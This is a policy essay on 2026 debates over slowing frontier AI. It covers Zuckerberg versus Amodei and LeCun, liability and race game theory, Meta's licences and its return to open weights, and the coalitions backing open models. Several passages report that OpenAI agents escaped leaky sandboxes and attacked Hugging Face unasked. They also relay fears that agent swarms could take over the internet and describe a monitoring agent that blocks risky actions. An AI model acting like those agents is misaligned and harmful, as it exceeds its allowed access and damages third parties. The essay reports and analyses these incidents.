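Supporters of oversight can accept much of what Zuckerberg says about concentrated power and still reject his conclusion. Auditors check the accounts of thousands of competing companies without deciding which of them may do business, and an AI inspector could check safety tests and security in the same way. Howard himself wanted people to be liable for harmful uses of AI and to disclose when they connected it to sensitive infrastructure, with careful safety checks and audits in advance for certain cases. All of these measures are compatible with having many developers.

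Compliance costs are still a concern. If an audit cost $5 million, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but double the cost of a $5 million one. OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this problem by exempting models below a high threshold. Public funding for audits would also help, as would rules based on a model's dangerous abilities rather than its developer's size.

The nuclear comparison offers some support for both sides. Zuckerberg's warning about centralisation would apply to an AI version of the Baruch Plan, which proposed a single international controller, but less to an AI version of the IAEA, which only inspects facilities that belong to others. However, an AI treaty could copy the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by letting the United States and China keep frontier models while asking other countries to go without them, which is close to what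 LeCun fears.

Some concentration of control may be unavoidable when a model is too dangerous to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards. Someone would have to identify these models and decide who could use them. Zuckerberg is right to distrust anyone who holds that power alone, but without outside oversight, it stays with the companies that built the models.

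## The argument that competition and liability make an agreement unnecessary

Zuckerberg also objects to coordination because he thinks AI companies already have enough reason to slow down when they need to. Whether they also need an agreement was a fairly abstract question until the summer of 2026, when people inside the leading companies began asking for a way to slow down together.

### The calls for a slowdown

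On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one. They wrote that competitive pressure discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone.

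The signatories included Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Zhao added, in a personal capacity, that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg took nearly the opposite view.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter. In this essay, published around 12 September, he wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a warning to the whole industry. It had done little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

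1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that the second raised legal difficulties and needed government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

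Altman and Musk backed the proposal at once, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it the right direction, according to the Korean news agency Yonhap. OpenAI also agreed to accept outside evaluators. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that safety measures had significant costs but that "pacing will be well worth this cost".

### Zuckerberg's reply

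Zuckerberg answered on X on 15 September without naming Amodei. He wrote that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and could do so on its own. He also said that labs faced "significant liability" if their models caused harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

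He repeated the argument in an NBC News interview released on 23 September, saying a lab that sees problems should take whatever time it needs internally. The interviewer paraphrased this as "Every AI company can police itself" (Stern, 2026, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*).

Zuckerberg's example was Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched that month. He said the company had delayed it for several months over safety and security, without calling for everyone else to do the same first. According to 龙, in *扎克伯格谈Muse* ("Zuckerberg on Muse"), Meta gives each user's agent its own secure virtual machine. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors the data going in and out and blocks risky actions until the user approves them. Muse had millions of users within two weeks, so the delay does not seem to have ruined its chances in the market.

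Muse is a favourable case for this argument because customers would probably abandon it if it leaked the passwords and private information it handles. But Amodei mainly wants to slow the development of stronger models, which can endanger people before anyone buys them.

Amodei himself provided a better example of a lab slowing down alone. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that a lab can act without an agreement. But Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is a small fraction of that time.

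### Two labs in a race

A lab might race even if it would prefer everyone to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that labs A and B compete for a $200 billion market. If they move at the same speed, each gets $100 billion. If only one races, it gets $130 billion and the careful lab gets $70 billion.

Each racing lab also has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident that frightens customers away from AI and costs both labs $100 billion. On average, then, each lab loses $20 billion for every lab that races. The table gives the expected results in billions of dollars:

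| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 110 |
| A races | A 110, B 50 | A 60, B 60 |

If lab B is careful, lab A earns $100 billion by being careful too and $110 billion by racing. If B races, A earns $50 billion by being careful and $60 billion by racing. Racing earns A an extra $10 billion either way, and B faces the same choice. Both labs therefore race and earn $60 billion each, although each would earn $100 billion if both were careful.

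Zuckerberg could reply that customers will blame the lab that causes an accident more than its rival. Suppose an accident costs the lab responsible $160 billion in lost business. Its expected loss from racing is then 0.2 × $160 billion = $32 billion, which is more than the $30 billion it gains from speed. Caution is then the better choice even for a lab acting alone, so no agreement is necessary. The argument from competition can therefore work, but only if customers punish careless labs severely enough.

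Competition and liability may make an agreement unnecessary for some products. But customers can punish only the failures they know and care about, and Zuckerberg claimed that nobody wants an agent misaligned with *them*. A criminal who wants an agent to break into a hospital has no reason to reject one that does. Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI models that attacked it, and the main one was not on sale, so no customer could have rejected it beforehand.

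### What liability would have to cover

Liability could fill this gap, because victims can sue a company whether or not they are its customers. On the day of Zuckerberg's post, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee that holding AI developers liable was the "best way to guarantee safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later he still said the government would not be a "liability shield" for them, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026).

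In the table, racing earns a lab $10 billion more than caution. With a 20 percent chance of an accident, damages would have to be more than

10 ÷ 0.2 = $50 billion

to make caution the better choice. If victims won only half their cases, damages would have to exceed $100 billion.

Rarer disasters are harder to deter. Suppose racing brings only a 1 percent chance of an accident. The expected loss of business falls to $1 billion, so racing earns $29 billion more than caution, and damages would have to exceed

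29 ÷ 0.01 = $2,900 billion.

Hardly any company could pay $2.9 trillion. A lab that could pay at most $500 billion would face an expected bill of $5 billion, so it would still race. If the accident caused $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $100 billion, more than three times what the lab gained by racing.

The nuclear industry has already had this problem. Japanese law made Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima plant, liable for nuclear damage without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance for the site. After the 2011 meltdowns, compensation reached trillions of yen, and the government took control of the company to keep it going.

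American law may also leave gaps. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, while experts warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents. A victim normally has to show that a company was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused the harm. Open weights make that harder to prove because somebody else may have altered the model since its release.

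Meta's experience partly supports Zuckerberg's argument. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) noted that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. It also agreed to a daily usage limit for teenagers, so liability can change a product. But the states had sued in 2023 over practices that went back years, and $18 billion is less than a third of Meta's 2024 profit of $62 billion. Lawsuits can eventually correct a harm that builds up slowly, but they would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

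Compulsory insurance, which Bengio has proposed, might work better because a careless lab would pay higher premiums before anything went wrong. But insurers would have to inspect the labs to set those premiums, so this kind of liability also depends on outside oversight.

In November a White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of Emergent, a software vendor. US aviation regulators similarly waive some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. This leniency can help the whole industry learn from accidents, but it also weakens the threat of liability that Zuckerberg is counting on.

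### Arguments against an agreement

Even if competition and liability are not enough, an agreement may not work any better. In the table, each lab can gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a promise to be careful. Countries have cheated too: the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Amodei's embedded evaluators would make cheating harder, but only at labs that let them in.

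An agreement could also protect the companies already in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for limits. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for a leader to join, but a company that is behind, as Meta was for much of 2025 and 2026, might lose its chance to catch up. Karpf still thought the status quo was likely to produce the worst outcomes. He also questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, an objection that applies to Zuckerberg's plan too.

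Foreign competition is a bigger problem for Amodei. Chinese open models are only months behind, so a slowdown of a year or two among labs in democratic countries could use up the whole lead, even if chip controls and a slower frontier held Chinese developers back somewhat. To slow down that long safely, Amodei probably needs China to take part, which is the hardest of his three steps.

Countries further behind have their own reasons to refuse. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said his country could not risk slowing down, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae* ("South Korean Science Minister Bae"). He said a country still catching up was in a completely different situation from a leader adjusting its speed, though he still urged caution about unlimited acceleration.

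But Zuckerberg's alternative doesn't solve the problem of foreign rivals. A lab that slows down alone falls behind both its Chinese and American competitors. If he is right that even a month's delay would harm the United States, each lab has a strong reason not to pause.

### Serving users and improving AI

Zuckerberg did suggest one restraint. He wrote that "committing the significant majority of compute towards serving people", rather than racing towards AI that improves itself, was among the best ways to develop AI safely. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Meta was making this commitment.

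Using most of its computing for customers does not limit how much a company has left for research. A company with 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity that used 60 percent for customers would still have 4 gigawatts for building stronger AI. In an interview on 25 September, Zuckerberg reportedly said that Meta was building a 5-gigawatt training cluster, and that enough computing power could "brute-force" AI with general human-level ability. He can keep his commitment to use the majority for users if Meta has even more capacity for serving them, but outsiders could not verify this.

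Inspectors could not tell from chip counts and electricity bills whether a model was answering a customer or writing code for its successor, since both tasks can involve much the same calculations. They would have to see the job records and learn who had ordered the work.

They would also need a rule for work that does both. Zuckerberg said in the same interview that Muse writes code in the background even for people who never ask for any. Training Muse to write better code helps those users and may also help Meta build its next model. Evaluators embedded in the company could look into such cases, but someone would first have to define "serving people".

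### LeCun's objections

LeCun, by then chairman of AMI Labs and no longer speaking for Meta, opposed a slowdown mainly because he thought better engineering could prevent the incidents that had prompted calls for one. In an interview published on 1 October, he called Amodei "completely deluded" and said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done what people asked, but their sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

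He made a similar point in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, he said that the incidents had mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards and that developers could control the risk through better system design and safety engineering. He also said at the event that developers could fine-tune language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers, as 박 reported.

LeCun is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. That weakens the case for a general slowdown, because labs could fix their sandboxes without slowing training. But OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack other companies, so the agents' behaviour was flawed as well as their sandboxes.

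The failures went beyond one company. Amodei admitted that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. LeCun said that many labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with letting them check their own work. Fine-tuning does little to secure the open models he favours, because users can undo it.

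## Motives: the charge of regulatory capture and Meta's own interests

LeCun also attacked the motives of executives who asked for regulation. In late October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. He told Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that their "fear-mongering" gave the lobbyists ammunition, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. That article names Sutskever instead of Amodei as the third executive.

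Hassabis denied to CNBC that Google DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture and said that people needed to discuss regulating superintelligent AI before it arrived, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle added that such rules often have two different groups of supporters. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from because the legal shops were closed.

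LeCun casts the worried scientists as the Baptists and the executives as the bootleggers. But the Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers' profits are not evidence of whether Sunday drinking did harm. To show that AI licensing is a bad idea, LeCun needed to show that it would protect the leading companies more than it would protect the public.

Altman's licensing proposal could have protected OpenAI, which had the money and lawyers to get a licence when many competitors did not. But OpenAI's founders wanted to exempt smaller projects. Two of the three companies LeCun accused, Google and OpenAI, also later defended open models in public, joining Meta and dozens of others in a July 2026 letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

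OpenAI's message in Washington was less friendly. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. It noted that closed-model labs stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of regulatory capture.

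Hassabis now also wants a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Member firms fund FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. An AI version would have the expertise that governments often lack, but the companies funding it could also write standards that suit themselves. Hassabis said the other major lab leaders broadly agreed with him. Their support would help get the body started but won't reassure anyone who shares LeCun's suspicions.

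### What Anthropic wants

In November 2026 LeCun, by then speaking for himself and running a rival company, accused Amodei of wanting open models outlawed. That July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, some observers had similarly accused Anthropic of favouring a ban to protect its business, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

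Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

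He asked for three other measures:

1. Governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
2. They should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
3. They should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

LeCun's accusation therefore misdescribes Anthropic's published position, but mandatory testing could still keep some open models off the market. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally good at designing a dangerous virus. The closed model's developer can show a regulator its filters and its checks on customers. The open model's developer has much less to show, because users can remove the filters and nobody is monitoring them, so the open model could fail a test that the closed one passes.

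Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. That is fair, but he also thinks guardrails are very difficult to put on open models, so he may have a good idea of how some tests would turn out.

All three measures would help Anthropic, which makes its money from closed models. The chip controls and the crackdown on distillation would hold back its cheapest competitors. But testing would also cost Anthropic money, and Amodei supported exempting start-ups' and universities' less capable models. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months and letting the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. Anthropic can afford the tests better than a small company can, but a company that only wanted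 to keep out rivals would have little reason to support a bill that exposed it to lawsuits.

Amodei thinks testing would work only if it were global and even the Chinese government took part. In that respect, his plan is closer to international oversight than anything in Zuckerberg's 2026 essay.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya found some of Anthropic's arguments hard to accept. It questioned how an industry that had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books could object when others learned from its models without permission. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle such a case. The firm also pointed out that Anthropic sells models to the US government, so its warnings about China are partly about which state has the technology. It argued that this may be good American policy but is not a safety argument.

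Meta has a similar history with books. Authors sued it for using pirate libraries, and in June 2025 a judge accepted its fair use defence. If companies may learn from anything they can observe, as Zuckerberg believes, others may at least treat Meta's models the way Meta treated the books, but Meta did not always allow this.

### Why openness paid for Meta

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's interests in his open letter of July 2024. He wrote that Apple had shaped his thinking by controlling the phones on which people used Meta's apps, charging developers fees, and blocking features Meta wanted to offer. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI as well, and an open model that many companies used and improved would make that less likely.

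He also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. In 2024 almost 98 percent of Meta's revenue came from advertising. The Decoder had suggested a comparison with Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away while earning money from the services on it. Free AI models make it cheaper to produce the videos, shops and chatbots that keep people on Facebook and Instagram, and they reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

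Outside developers could save Meta money directly. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they might find ways to run its models 10 percent more cheaply. If Meta spent $10 billion on running them, the saving would be:

$10 billion × 0.10 = $1 billion

Patel asked whether he would still publish a model that cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg said he would, as long as it was helping Meta. He also said he had not committed to publishing everything, and would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made publication irresponsible.

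In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers lobbied against open source because it threatened their revenue. By the same reasoning, Meta lobbied for open source because it helped Meta. Neither observation is very damaging, since companies usually support policies that benefit them, and Zuckerberg had explained his reasons publicly.

His business has changed since then. Meta now sells access to its models, and The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* reported that the cheapest version of Muse Spark 1.2 cost 20 cents per million output tokens for customers who also gave Meta their data. *Meta Sparks A Price War* pointed out that Meta can subsidise low prices with advertising, unlike labs that depend on subscriptions and model sales. Meta can probably still afford to give away a good model. But if the free weights are as good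 as the model it sells, the two compete, which gives Meta a commercial reason to keep its best model closed.

### The conditions on Llama

Llama's licence protected Meta's interests too. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed Meta's permission to use it. This rule covered giants such as Google, but not a start-up that became popular later. Meta could therefore refuse Llama to its largest rivals while nearly everyone else used it for free. A court filing in 2025 also revealed that Meta took a share of the revenue from some companies that hosted Llama for their customers.

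Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve another large language model. This ban covered distillation, which Zuckerberg defended three years later as ordinary learning. Meta relaxed the rule in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Developers could use that model's outputs to improve other models if they put "Llama" in the new model's name.

The companies' present views on distillation match their positions in the market. Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models, wants a crackdown, and Meta, which has spent much of the past two years catching up, does not. Falling behind does not fully explain Meta's change of position, however, because Meta relaxed its rule against others using its models for distillation before Llama 4 disappointed developers in 2025.

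### Meta's thresholds for release

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, set conditions for releasing a model. The framework dealt with catastrophes such as the spread of a deadly biological agent, or a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. Meta would rate each model by how much it helped someone cause one:

- **Moderate risk:** the model gives no significant help, and Meta can release it with appropriate safeguards.
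- **High risk:** the model gives significant help but not enough to carry out the attack. Meta keeps it in-house until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Critical risk:** the model would uniquely enable the attack, and Meta cannot reduce the danger. Meta stops developing it.

Meta thus accepted that some models are too dangerous to publish, and that a developer should stop work on some of them before they are finished. Bengio agrees on both points, but he wants the evidence judged by independent experts rather than by Meta, which judges its own models under the framework.

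The word "uniquely" also makes the strictest rule depend on what other companies do. If a competitor has already published a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger Meta's own release would add, but it means that a company behind its competitors would rarely have to stop, however dangerous its models became.

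Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, where he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Many readers took this as a retreat from openness, although he had told Patel something similar 15 months earlier.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. Keeping it closed made commercial sense, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, also contains a serious safety reason. Meta could not rule out in testing that the model, without safeguards, would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so the company rated it high risk in that area.

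Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who repeatedly tried to misuse it, and monitoring suspicious behaviour over time. These measures are much weaker once people can download the weights.

### The return to open weights

Meta began publishing models again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*. When Meta released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish that model's weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

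Meta kept the August promise 66 days later, on 15 October, when it released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced the release, and the title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the Meta-founded software project PyTorch, confirmed the version. Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model by then, because the company had launched Muse Wonder days earlier and kept it closed.

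| Model | Date | Weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Published | Permission required above 700 million monthly users; no use of outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Published | Same user limit; developers may train on outputs if the new model's name includes "Llama" |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Published | Same user limit; no rights for developers based in the EU |
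| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Meta controls access |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch | Meta controls access |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Meta controls access |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Published | Separate licence required above $20 million in monthly revenue |

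Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reported the revenue limit and reads it as covering a company's entire business. The limit equals $240 million a year, so on that reading it would affect many companies far too small to reach the old limit of 700 million users. Lambert also reported that products using the model must display "Built with Muse", and that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. The licence does allow internal research and applications, and Lambert expected Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

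In 2026, Meta's terms became stricter as its models became more valuable. Anyone can use the small Glimmer on standard open-source terms, larger businesses need permission to use Muse Spark Open, and nobody outside Meta can download Muse Wonder. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). OpenAI also publishes some models while keeping its strongest ones closed.

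Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that Meta's return to open source was also an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it gave Meta a political argument for support from users and the government. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

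Kitson suggested that EU law gives Meta another incentive, because it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. This incentive is probably minor, since the exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the restrictions in Meta's licence may disqualify Muse Spark Open.

### Was Meta sincere?

Meta's record suggests that it did not publish models purely on principle, and Zuckerberg never quite claimed that it did. He said openness was good for both Meta and the world, and he reserved the right to withhold models. His conduct since 2023 fits that position fairly well.

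It fits Zuckerberg's recent rhetoric less well. On the Sources podcast in September 2026, he said that some labs were training more advanced models without releasing them, and called this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He also admitted that not everything Meta does is open source. He was criticising labs that keep models entirely to themselves, so the criticism doesn't strictly apply to a company that releases a closed model as a product. But his argument for a balance of power is weaker if Meta can switch off the most capable model it offers people.

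Meta's stated concern about safety is also hard to separate from its commercial interests, because both give it a reason to keep its best model closed. A case where the two conflicted would be more revealing, such as a model that was safe to publish but would take customers from a service Meta sells. Muse Spark Open is only a partial test, because Meta already had two newer models when it released the weights.

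The way Meta cleared that model is more worrying. In April, Meta relied partly on monitoring to make Muse Spark safe enough, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies. In October, it said that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training and met the thresholds for release. Yet in the same announcement it recommended a tool for training the model further, and further training is also how users remove safeguards.

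Meta may have concluded that publishing the weights would add little to an existing danger. Its April report compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the obstacles that usually stop an attacker. On biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50 and the best open model scored 56. Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats, by 67 to 53. These scores make the decision to publish more defensible, but Meta did not use them to justify it in the October announcement.

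### When motives matter

A company's interests do not make its arguments wrong. Amodei says that nobody can recall published weights, and this would be just as true if he sold open models. Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power would be no weaker if Meta had no products to sell. If a profit motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both Anthropic's warnings and Meta's reassurances. People with no AI company to protect also disagree. Bengio wants governments to license frontier models, while Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for his research.

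Motives matter more when a company asks people to take its word for something. Suppose 80 percent of new models are safe to publish, and a developer calls 95 percent of the safe ones safe. If commercial pressure leads it to call 60 percent of the dangerous ones safe too, the chance that a model it calls safe really is safe would be:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 86 percent

An independent tester who wrongly cleared only 10 percent of the dangerous models would be much more informative:

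(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 97 percent

The numbers are invented, but the problem applies to every developer. Meta has a reason to underestimate the danger of a model it wants to publish. Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate the danger of open models and to underestimate that of the closed ones it sells. Open weights have an advantage because outsiders can download Muse Spark Open and repeat Meta's safety tests without permission. With Muse Wonder or Anthropic's models, they can run only the tests the company allows. But if outsiders find that Meta was wrong about Muse Spark Open, it will be too late to withdraw the model.

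## The alliances formed around open models

Meta had commercial reasons to favour open models, but chip makers, start-ups, universities, free-market groups and several governments also spoke up for them between 2023 and 2026, often through coalitions. Meta co-founded one coalition and had a smaller role, or none, in the others. None of the coalitions listed opposition to an international agency among its demands.

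### The Mozilla statement

The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared at the end of October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, hosted it, and the first two names on it are Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman of Mozilla. More than 1,800 people eventually signed, including LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

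The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but they called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power, but didn't say which kind they meant. They didn't mention a treaty, agency or licence, and one of their aims was to help regulators monitor large AI systems.

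The signatories admitted they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. Someone could sign the statement and still support an IAEA for AI, so LeCun's own speeches are better evidence of his views than his signature. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a narrower request in a joint letter, asking the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models.

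### The AI Alliance

Meta had a much larger role in the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM on 5 December 2023. The alliance had more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, Howard's group fast.ai, NASA, the European physics laboratory CERN and many universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were missing.

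IBM's research chief, Darío Gil, complained that the past year's discussion of AI had focused on "a very small number of institutions", as Weiss (2023) reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*. Asked which ones he meant, Gil replied, "You know who." IBM wanted companies outside that group to get more attention.

Most of the Alliance's six aims were practical, such as shared safety tests, open models and training in AI skills. It also planned to educate policymakers about "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules that target particular uses of AI. This approach is close to LeCun's view that governments should regulate products and leave research alone.

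The AI Alliance went into more detail in March 2025, when the US government asked for advice on its AI plans. It opposed export controls on open models and wanted federal agencies to favour such models when buying AI. It also wanted international coordination on American terms, asking Washington to promote "risk-based, interoperable frameworks" abroad and to make sure that global policies matched American practice. The Alliance said it was not speaking for any particular member, so its response is weak evidence of Meta's own position.

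In June 2025 the AI Alliance set up two nonprofit bodies, one for research and one for advocacy. It announced that a representative from Meta would co-chair both boards with Anthony Annunziata of IBM. The Alliance's *Leadership* page, which dates from after LeCun became the Alliance's chief science adviser in April 2026, lists nobody from Meta on either board. It is unclear whether Meta gave up the seats or never filled them. LeCun now sits on the research body's board.

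The advocacy body still lists Meta among the AI Alliance's more than 200 member organisations. According to the Alliance, the body warns prospective members of a "major threat" that regulation could block open models, and uses their fees for campaigns aimed at Congress and federal agencies.

### The 2026 campaign for open weights

By 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft, which had not joined the Alliance at its launch, were leading the campaign for open models. On 24 July they published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 23 other organisations, including Meta.

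Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which alarmed investors and prompted talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* added that reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models had appeared four days earlier. Without mentioning China, the signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

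They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also defended distillation but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern that called for targeted legal remedies.

By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft's copy. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX were among them, but Anthropic was not. Meta's leading model was closed at the time, and the company did not publish Muse Glimmer until 17 days after the letter appeared.

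On 27 July, Nvidia started a second coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for cyber defence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 partners, and Meta is not one of them. Nvidia opposed "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems but said openness needed strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse.

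### What the coalitions opposed

| Coalition | Meta's role | International oversight | Licensing | Limits on open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla statement, 2023 | LeCun and Pineau signed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Rejected proprietary control as the only safe path |
| AI Alliance, from 2023 | Co-founder | Wanted frameworks based on US practice | No stated position at launch | Opposed export controls on open models |
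| Open-weights letter, 2026 | One of 25 original signatories | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposed "premature restrictions" |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, 2026 | Not a listed partner | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposed "blanket restrictions" |

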